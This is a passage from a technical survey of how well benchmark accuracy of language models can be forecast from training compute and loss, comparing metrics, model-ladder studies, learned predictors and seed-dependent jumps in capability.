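A model often learns what kind of answer fits before it learns which answer is right. When asked for the capital of Australia, a weak model might give most of its probability to text that isn't a city. A better model shifts probability toward Australian cities, which makes both Canberra and Sydney more likely. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased, but at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

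Wei's team had seen a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together until a certain scale, where they separated and accuracy rose.

The correct option's share of the probability often does not determine whether the model answers correctly. On a four-option question, the model is right if that share is above 50% and wrong if it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. If the correct option has 40% and the others have 20% each, the model is right, but if one of the others has the remaining 60%, it is wrong.

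### How much predictability is lost

The team measured the effect on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five model families with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. They used several kinds of correlation, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises every time compute does.

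On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability didn't change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Restricting the probabilities to the available options cut the figure to about 40%. Using the Brier score made little further difference, but using accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks followed much the same pattern.

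Part of the last drop comes from the measure itself. A question that switches once from wrong to right can have a correlation of at most about 0.87, however orderly the models are, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch comes in the middle half of the series. This limit does not affect the fall from 90% to 40%, because the scores before and after that fall are both continuous.

The experiment measured correlations in models whose scores the team already had. It did not include a back-test, so it shows where the relationship with compute weakens but not how many points a forecast would miss by. Several of the series were snapshots of a single 7-billion-parameter model during training, so compute grew only because the model trained on more tokens.

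The correlations are also for single questions, which are harder to forecast than a benchmark average. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not cancel out across questions, because their effect depends on whether a wrong option is close to becoming more probable than the correct answer. That is a fair objection to using average probabilities, but Epoch AI's back-test shows that average accuracy can still be fairly predictable.

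The two Schaeffer papers report compatible findings about the Brier score, which removed LaMDA's jumps in one paper but did not restore the correlation with compute in the other. A score can change without sudden jumps and still rise and fall as compute grows, because the probabilities of the wrong options also rise and fall.

### Arithmetic, completion and multiple choice compared

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives a general formula for this kind of scoring. Accuracy at scale s is the probability that Z_s exceeds τ, where Z_s is an underlying score that can improve gradually and τ is the threshold for a correct answer.

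Accuracy rises more abruptly when the underlying score varies less across questions. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, and their average is one unit below the threshold for a small model, at the threshold for a medium one and one unit above it for a large one. If the standard deviation across questions is 0.5, accuracy goes from 2% to 50% to 98%. If it is 2, accuracy goes from 31% to 50% to 69%.

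This may help explain why GPT-3's scores rose abruptly on arithmetic and steadily on HellaSwag. Sums with the same number of digits are similar, so a model may start getting many of them right at about the same scale. HellaSwag's scenes vary more, and some are easy even for small models. This explains MMLU's results less well, because its questions cover 57 subjects and models still scored near chance up to about 10^22 FLOP. Subject matter is also a poor predictor of abrupt improvement. When Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-bench tasks by keyword, arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of abrupt improvements, while analogies and word senses had some of the highest.

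In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts under two metrics for 30 benchmarks. They fitted scaling laws to models with up to about 1 billion parameters and predicted the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. They forecast both the usual score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests, and bits per byte, which is the penalty on the correct answer divided by its length. The errors below are percentages of the true value.

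| Benchmark | Error for the usual score | Error for bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| ARC Challenge (multiple choice) | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 2.5% | 0.5% |
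| SQuAD (reading) | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Bits per byte, a continuous metric, was easier to forecast than the usual score on 73% of the benchmarks. The difference was large on GSM8K and MBPP, where small models rarely produce a fully correct answer, and slight on HellaSwag, where accuracy was already predictable. On SQuAD, however, the usual score was much easier to forecast.

The two columns measure errors in different quantities. The 5.9% for GSM8K is an error in predicting bits per byte, so it doesn't mean that GSM8K accuracy can be predicted that closely.

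### When only a fully correct answer counts

Smooth metrics give credit for progress that may be of no use to the user. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Both would score as nearly right under token edit distance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want. For many uses, people want exact match, even though its scores can jump as models scale.

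Compounding matters even more in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to them, assuming that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that gets 99% of steps right would then finish a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it would finish a 693-step task half the time. Its score on a single-step benchmark would rise by less than one percentage point, while the length of task it could finish half the time would grow tenfold. The formula would not hold for models that notice and fix their errors.

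A two-step forecast of fully correct answers can still start from a smooth metric, and several methods use such metrics, but a smooth metric does not always contain the information needed to predict accuracy. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections and checked how often small models could identify which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. On two coding benchmarks, comparing the small models' accuracy was little better than chance, while comparing the probabilities they gave to correct answers identified the better collection about 80% of the time.

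On two mathematics benchmarks, neither measure could predict which larger model would be more accurate. However, the small models' probabilities, a smooth measure, predicted the larger models' probabilities correctly in over 80% of comparisons.

The best measure can also change with scale. On several of the multiple-choice tests that Magnusson and colleagues used, the probability of the correct answer predicted better when the small models were far below the target's compute. Once they were within a factor of ten of it, accuracy and other measures that account for the wrong options tended to predict better.

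Scaling laws for two scoring rules can fit about equally well and still support opposite conclusions. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examines how pretraining interacts with retrieval, which lets a model look up documents. Its scaling laws for the penalty on the correct answer and for the rate of wrong choices had average errors of 6.29% and 6.30%. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval on all six multiple-choice benchmarks when scored by the rate of wrong choices, but the pattern reversed on five of the six when they were scored by the penalty.

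## Studies that train a series of models to test extrapolation

The models in Epoch AI's back-test came from 11 architectures and were trained on different text with different settings. If one of them scores above the curve, it is hard to tell whether the curve is wrong or the model had better data. Several teams have therefore trained a model ladder, a series of models with the same design and mixture of training text but increasing compute, and used the smaller models to forecast the scores of the larger ones.

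Training every model with the same recipe removes most of the differences between them that are unrelated to scale. The team can also measure each model's loss, which Finnveden had to estimate for PaLM. But the results apply only to that recipe, and the models are fairly small because the team has to pay to train all of them. The largest target model in any of these series used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model.

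### An average over 17 tests

For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter.

Their forecast has two steps. The first predicts the loss on C4 text from the compute, C, and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

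L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(-η))·C^(-η)

E is the floor, and a, b and η are fitted constants. This is the Chinchilla law with equal exponents for parameters and data. Changing M changes the bracketed term but not the exponent, so models with 20 tokens per parameter and models with 640 improve at the same rate as compute grows, from different starting points.

The second step converts loss to an error rate, the share of wrong answers averaged over 17 tests:

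error rate = ε - k·e^(-γL)

Setting ε and k to 1 and γ to the number of tokens in the answer gives the exact-match formula of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Gadre's team instead fitted all three constants.

The team needed only five models, each with at most 411 million parameters, to fit the first step, which predicts loss. To fit the second, which predicts the average error rate, it added a model with 1.4 billion parameters. It then forecast the results of two larger runs on RedPajama, one with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the other with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. Both loss forecasts were within 0.7% of the true value. The forecasts of the average error rate were off by 0.05% and 3.6% of the true value.

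The 0.05% error must be partly luck, because it amounts to less than 0.05 percentage points, well within the chance variation of benchmark scores. It also depended on including the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second fit. Without that model, the error rose to 10.64%, and the forecast had to extrapolate to a target that used about 280 times the compute of the largest remaining model, rather than about 24 times.

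Forecasts for individual tests were much less accurate than forecasts for the average across tests. The table shows how far the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were off, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
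| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If the true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 80% would be 24 percentage points. HellaSwag's place at the bottom is surprising, since other teams forecast it well. The formula may be the cause, because its accuracy curve only gets steeper as loss falls and never levels off. Krajewski and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy gains speed up at low compute and slow down at high compute, a pattern that a sigmoid can fit but this formula cannot.

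### Single tests and a much longer gap

Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast accuracy on individual benchmarks and to extrapolate further. They trained a ladder of models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is 20 tokens per parameter. The 16 runs together took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. The targets were an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

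Like Meta's forecast for Llama 3, the team's forecast predicts task loss first and then converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid. Weak models may show only the bottom of this S-shaped curve, so the team added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to fix the top. They also smoothed scores across neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and discarded the first tenth of each run as too noisy.

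On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (a test of reasoning about social situations), the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual accuracy for both target models. On the two ARC tests, they were 8 to 11 points too low because the first step predicted a higher task loss than the target models reached.

A large error in the loss forecast does not always lead to a large error in the accuracy forecast. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loss forecast for the smaller target was off by 11.7%, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 4.2%. The fitted sigmoid for this test is shallow, so an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by at most half a point. On HellaSwag, the same error could change it by 2.3 points, but the HellaSwag loss was the easiest to predict.

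Bhagia's team also tried replacing task loss with general loss on C4 text. This was slightly more accurate on average across the eight tests, with errors of about 2.0 and 3.4 points for the two targets, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 for task loss. It cut the errors on the ARC tests to between 1 and 2.5 points but raised those on HellaSwag and Social IQa to around 4. The team still recommends task loss in general, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because loss on ordinary web text may not predict scores well on tests of unusual subjects.

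The team tested whether a forecaster can know in advance which tests will be hard to predict by measuring how much task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of its small models. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter target. But the correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. Checking for noise is sensible and takes little compute, but this is weak evidence that it identifies the bad forecasts.

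The size of the ladder had a clearer effect on forecast error. The MMLU forecast for the smaller target was off by 1.3% of the true score with the full ladder, and by about 12% with a ladder that used only 0.1% of the target's compute. Adding larger models reduced the errors more than training the existing ones longer.

The team later used the same ladder to forecast the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens. Training this model took almost 600 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. Forecast errors grew overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

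### A power law in log accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues predicted normalised accuracy Q directly from training compute C, without predicting loss first, by fitting -log Q = A·C^(-α). Their 130 experiments include models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics, so that even fairly small models would make some progress on code and mathematics.

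They fitted the curve to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit because those scores were too noisy. The average error on the 12 tests was 2.0 points. (The 1.5 points mentioned earlier come from the team's separate comparison with two-step forecasts.) Epoch AI's error was 6 points over one order of magnitude, even though it was forecasting averages. The forecasts here extrapolated a little less far, but much of the improvement probably comes from the fixed recipe.

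The table gives errors in percentage points for both ladders.

| Test | Bhagia, 7 billion | Bhagia, 13 billion | Krajewski |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completion) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 | – |
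| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 | – |
| SciQ (science) | – | – | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | – | – | 1.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | – | – | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA (recall) | – | – | 2.6 |
| WebQS (recall) | – | – | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | – | 5.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | – | – | 1.7 |
| LBPP (short programs) | – | – | 1.5 |

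ARC Challenge had the largest errors in one ladder and nearly the smallest in the other, so how predictable a test is depends partly on the ladder. In Krajewski's ladder, errors measured in points make the tests with open answers look easier to forecast than they were. An error of 1.5 points on LBPP was 13% of the true score, because the models solved only about a tenth of the problems. The error was almost 10% of the score on GSM8K and 6% on TriviaQA, but below 3% on most of the multiple-choice tests.

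The team compared its curve with a broken power law, which has more constants and allows the slope to change once. Each was more accurate on six tests, but the simple curve had the lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.5, mainly because its worst misses were smaller. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, -log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, covers models trained with different numbers of tokens per parameter. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included all the runs with 160 tokens per parameter.

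Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are reliable only above a level of compute that varies by test. The 5-point rule makes the fit cleaner, but it also prevents the method from forecasting a test on which all the small models still score no better than chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses this problem by giving small models extra help.

### Six kinds of trend

Lourie and colleagues took their 46 tests and 104 models from Gadre's team. They kept the tests on which the models barely beat chance. Eighteen of the tests (39%) improved predictably, following the kind of curve that Gadre's team had fitted to the average. Lourie's team sorted the rest into five other classes.

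The examples for the nonmonotonic and trendless classes in the table below come from Lourie's team. The other examples are tests from other sources that fit the class descriptions.

| Class | As loss falls, accuracy ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | improves along a smooth curve | HellaSwag in Bhagia's ladder |
| Inverse | gets worse | Redefine, tested on PaLM |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction | CommonsenseQA in Gadre's models |
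| Noisy | improves, but with a lot of scatter | OpenBookQA in Bhagia's ladder |
| Trendless | shows no clear direction | BoolQ in Magnusson's models |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, then rises steeply | Three-digit addition, tested on GPT-3 |

Lourie's team also compared Gadre's models with those that Magnusson's team had trained to compare text collections. The two sets share ten tests, and both include models trained on C4. Three of the tests showed clearly different trends in the two sets. CommonsenseQA accuracy changed direction in Gadre's models but improved cleanly in Magnusson's. MMLU accuracy rose in both, but with a different shape and a different amount of noise. BoolQ had a visible trend in Gadre's models and none in Magnusson's. Lourie's team attributes this to the narrower range of losses in Magnusson's models, so a forecaster who sees no trend may have trained models that are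 too similar.

It is harder to say why the CommonsenseQA trend changed. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, but the two teams also used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples. At least one difference between the test suites was a mistake. The software that Gadre's team used had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, which can make a better model score lower. A later version fixed the key, and Lourie's team left that test out of its analysis.

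### Changing the format or the text

Bhagia's team found the clearest effect of test format by giving the same models the same questions in two formats. In the team's main experiments, the prompt omits the list of options, and the model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest loss. In the second format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model chooses a letter.

With the first format, accuracy rose smoothly from the smallest models up. With letters, the two targets' accuracy was at chance early in training, then rose quickly, then slowly. For each model, the quick rise came at the same point on every test, around 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Given the number of tokens per step, those points correspond to about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively. The similar figures suggest that the models were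 learning one skill, matching an answer to its letter, rather than eight different kinds of knowledge at once.

The largest run in the ladder used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the jump could not have appeared in any of the small models. The team therefore fitted its letter-format forecasts to checkpoints taken after the jump in the target models' own training runs. The resulting MMLU forecasts were accurate to within 0.4 points, but they required up to half of one target's training run and a quarter of the other's. A developer could use such a forecast only after training had begun, to decide whether to finish the run.

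Changing the training text can remove a trend. When Krajewski's team repeated its experiment on C4 alone, the models scored more than 10 points above chance on only 8 of the 12 tests, though the curve still fitted those eight well. The models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Accuracy on both had looked predictable because the first experiment's training text contained plenty of each.

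The text used to measure loss also matters, at least when comparing training collections. On HellaSwag, Lourie's team found that models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed much better at a given loss. The same switch caused the reversal on CoQA described earlier, which also favoured C4. A plausible explanation is that C4 is filtered English text, so models trained on it predict code poorly relative to their ability in English. A C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model would therefore be better at English.

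This is a serious problem for anyone using loss to choose between datasets, but a much less serious one for a developer who has already chosen, because all the models in the series then share the same training text.

### Why the results are compatible

Gadre's team reports reliable scaling, and Lourie's team finds unreliable scaling in the same models. Both are right, and much of the difference comes from averaging across tests, which lets misses on individual tests partly cancel. In the RedPajama row above, the forecast for a single test misses by 13% on average. If 17 such misses were independent, the forecast of the tests' average would be off by about 3%, which is close to the larger misses that Gadre's team reports for averages.

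The teams also chose their tests differently. Gadre's average includes only tests on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance. Bhagia's eight tests exclude BoolQ and WinoGrande because the results were noisy. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a method works under good conditions, but they leave out many tests a developer might care about. They also do not guarantee regular trends. CommonsenseQA is one of Gadre's 17 tests, although its accuracy changes direction across the same models.

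The 39% is the share of tests that follow one particular formula, not a success rate for forecasting in general. Lourie's team counts S-shaped trends as breakthroughs, which it considers hard to extrapolate, while Bhagia's and Krajewski's teams deliberately fit S-shaped curves. Lourie's team also didn't measure forecasting errors. A noisy trend can still give a forecast that is accurate to a few points, and a test on which accuracy stays flat is easy to forecast until accuracy starts to change.

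The distance extrapolated explains only part of the remaining difference. Krajewski's targets were at most 6.7 times beyond the fitted range, and Gadre's result no longer held when the gap widened from 24-fold to 280-fold. Yet Bhagia's forecasts for HellaSwag and PIQA remained accurate across a gap of almost 600-fold. Both tests have a steady trend and little noise, and the small models already scored well above chance on them.

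### Arithmetic, common sense and knowledge

Two studies from October 2025 compare types of task directly, although neither trained its own ladder from scratch. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and fine-tuned versions that accept longer prompts. They then varied the number of solved examples in the prompt, up to 511, and fitted this formula:

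score = [1 - exp(-A·(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 - exp(-B·(n/n₀)^β)]

C is training compute, n is the length of the prompt, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each type of task. Another factor cuts the predicted score to nearly zero if the prompt is longer than the model can handle. The team multiplied the terms because a weak model gains little from more examples, and a strong one may do badly without any.

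The average errors were 1.0 point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common sense and 0.7 for translation (scored by BLEU). The fitted constants imply that the larger model's highest possible score is about 15% in arithmetic, 16% in translation and a little over 60% in common sense. As a share of these maxima, the errors are all between 4% and 7%.

The compute term is also poorly tested, because one base model used only twice as much compute as the other. The team checked the formula on five other models, and its forecasts were again more accurate within a series than across developers. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which comes from the same series and used about five times as much compute, the errors were 0.2 points in arithmetic, 3.1 in common sense and 2.5 in translation. For four models from other developers, the errors averaged 5.4, 10.5 and 4.7 points. The largest was 26 points, in common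 sense for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. Across the OPT series, arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU stayed between 19% and 20%, although the loss on those questions fell by 31%. Accuracy at recognising paraphrased questions stayed around 60%.

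Marín calls the flat results capability ceilings and suggests that parameters beyond 1 or 2 billion add little on tasks that need knowledge. The MMLU results are better described as a floor, because the scores are close to chance. With only 250 questions, a score of 20% is less than two standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. Because every model answered the same questions, a shared bias toward one answer letter could also produce constant scores below chance. Bhagia's results show that a flat stretch in multiple-choice accuracy is little help in predicting accuracy at larger scales.

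The models are also old. OPT dates from 2022 and Pythia from 2023, and Marín, who ran the experiments in January 2024, notes that current models are considerably more complex. More recent models of modest size do well at school mathematics if their training text contains enough of it. Judging by the reported errors, the held-out models from Krajewski's team, which had at most 17 billion parameters, solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. The contrast between arithmetic and MMLU is real for OPT and Pythia, but it is weak evidence about mathematics in general.

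### A learned predictor

If no single formula suits every test, a forecaster could try to learn the shapes of accuracy curves from data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue these curves. They trained it on 9,504 curves, one for each of 66 tests on 144 runs released by Magnusson's team. The runs covered six model sizes and 24 text collections.

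NeuNeu receives a model's accuracy over the first 20% of its training, the amounts of compute between those measurements, and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%, with a range of uncertainty. Its average error on the 66 tests was 1.99 points. A logistic curve that converts average loss to accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

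The table compares these two methods with simply predicting each test's average accuracy in the training data. Errors are in points.

| Test | Average accuracy | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

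BoolQ remained hard for every method, but NeuNeu cut the error by half or more on most of the other tests. It also did well on 13 tests excluded from its training data. It predicted the course of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and of a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, while the logistic curve's errors on these models were about four times as large as its errors on familiar ones. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

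Most of the network's advantage over the logistic curve comes from using the run's earlier scores, which the logistic curve does not use. A version of the network without token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement. The test-by-test comparison also lacks the simplest baseline, which would predict that the score stays at its latest observed value.

NeuNeu's task is easier than forecasting a larger model before training it, because NeuNeu needs the first fifth of the run. Its longest forecast therefore covers a fivefold increase in compute. The OLMo-3-7B experiment in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also forecast the rest of a run, but over an 18-fold increase. By contrast, the neural network that Ye's team built had no results from the largest PaLM model, and its forecast missed by 27 points. Hu and colleagues limited their work to multiple-choice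 tests, so NeuNeu's accuracy in forecasting scores on tests that require written mathematics or working programs is unknown.

### How small the models can be

Every ladder depends on the small models being as good as their size allows. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters for forecasting loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

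With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore makes the smallest models in a series look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the curve. Gadre's team searched 435 configurations before choosing its small models, while Bhagia's team used a rule to derive most settings from those of its 7-billion-parameter target.

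Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. The team repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of the loss floor varied widely. This uncertainty could affect the choice of model design. In a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, one won at very large scale if each had its own fitted floor, and the other won if they shared one.

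The team also found that, for both designs, models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several easy tests, such as ARC Easy. This supports the assumption that Finnveden called crucial, but only for models trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use the loss of small models to compare architectures, but needs more than loss to compare datasets.

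## Experiments on tasks that improve suddenly

A team that trains one model of each size can't tell whether a jump in accuracy came from the extra size or from luck. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. These repeat runs are too expensive with large models, so the evidence comes from small ones.

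### Two outcomes at the same size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. It trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, separating models that could add the longer numbers from those that could not.

As the models grew, the most common score jumped, much as GPT-3's arithmetic scores had. But the average score and the share of models with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, except between two layers and three, where successful models suddenly appeared. The team regards three layers as the minimum capacity for this task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

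Suppose that a model scores 90% if it has learned a skill and 0% if it hasn't, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0 or 90. About 63% of the time, the four scores show a single jump, though not always at the same model size. About 30% of the time, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, which could be mistaken for noise or inverse scaling. The average score across many runs is easy to extrapolate, but no individual model gets that score. A developer planning one large run therefore needs to know its chance of success, and estimating that takes many runs. If the true chance is 30%, the standard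 error is 14 points with ten runs and 3 points with 200.

The team ran similar experiments on three other tasks. In the counting task, models had to write out a run of consecutive numbers longer than any they had trained on. In the question task, models turned statements into questions after training on examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. For MMLU, the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of fully trained Qwen2.5 models to random values, then continued training them on news text mixed with 10% MMLU practice questions.

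| Task | Models | Seeds per size | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 to 12 layers | 200 | Two clusters from 3 layers up |
| Counting | 1 to 8 layers | 250 | Two clusters at some sizes; the failures disappear at the largest |
| MMLU | 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | Near 0%, or 25% and above |
| MMLU | 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | All around 25% or above |
| Questions | 3 layers | 80 | One cluster around 70% |
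| Questions | 6 layers | 80 | Most at 100%, some at 0% |

On the counting task, one series of models improved steadily and another jumped, although both had the same data and settings. Average accuracy also followed a U-shaped trend as four-layer models were made wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of models that succeeded, while the successful ones kept improving throughout. Some of the U-shaped curves from the inverse scaling contest could have the same cause, but testing that would take many runs of large models.

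All-or-nothing scoring, which can create jumps on other tasks, does not explain these clusters. For addition, the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest penalty on any token in the answer, averaged over the test sums. The two clusters remained. The clusters on MMLU also remained when the team measured the penalty on the answers.

The MMLU results reflect answer format more than knowledge. The models near 0% had failed to answer in the required form, so the main difference was between models that had relearned the form and those that hadn't. The larger model also made five passes over the data, compared with two for the smaller one, so size may not be the only reason it did better.

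### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when sudden improvements occurred in Pythia models, whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The four tasks were copying a sequence, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people receives an action. For each task and model, they looked for the first saved copy that gave the correct next token the highest probability.

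Models learned the tasks at different times depending on the seed, and larger models learned them earlier on average. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token rose steeply from one checkpoint to the next, so the jump was visible in a continuous measure too.

The jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the copying task, for example, one head began to focus on the previous token and another on the place to copy from. To test whether these changes caused the jump, the team took the model saved just before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the model saved just after. This recovered most of the improvement. Some gain was to be expected because the team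 had picked the heads that helped most, but the team changed nothing else in the earlier model, so attention is a plausible bottleneck.

Experiments on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern support this. On one task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the correct pattern. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find, and more attention heads made it easier. The researchers suggest that each head searches independently, which would also explain why the timing of the improvement is partly random.

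These skills are elementary, and the models have fewer than a billion parameters. The team also based its main results on a single prompt per task, because accuracy jumped at different times for different prompts for the same task. Accuracy averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually, even for one skill in one model.

### Tests that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models of different sizes had the same accuracy at the same loss, as Finnveden had assumed.

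Eight of the benchmarks improved from the start, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE and WinoGrande. The other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The team describes them with a simple rule, in which η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls:

normalised accuracy = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

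On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options 25%. The team did not repeat this check on the two mathematics tests, where only a correct final answer counts, so all-or-nothing scoring may account for part of those jumps.

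Accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval might have improved late because models first had to learn to match answers to letters, a skill Bhagia's models acquired suddenly. But RACE uses a similar format, and accuracy on it improved from the start. The team thinks the four tests with late improvement are simply harder.

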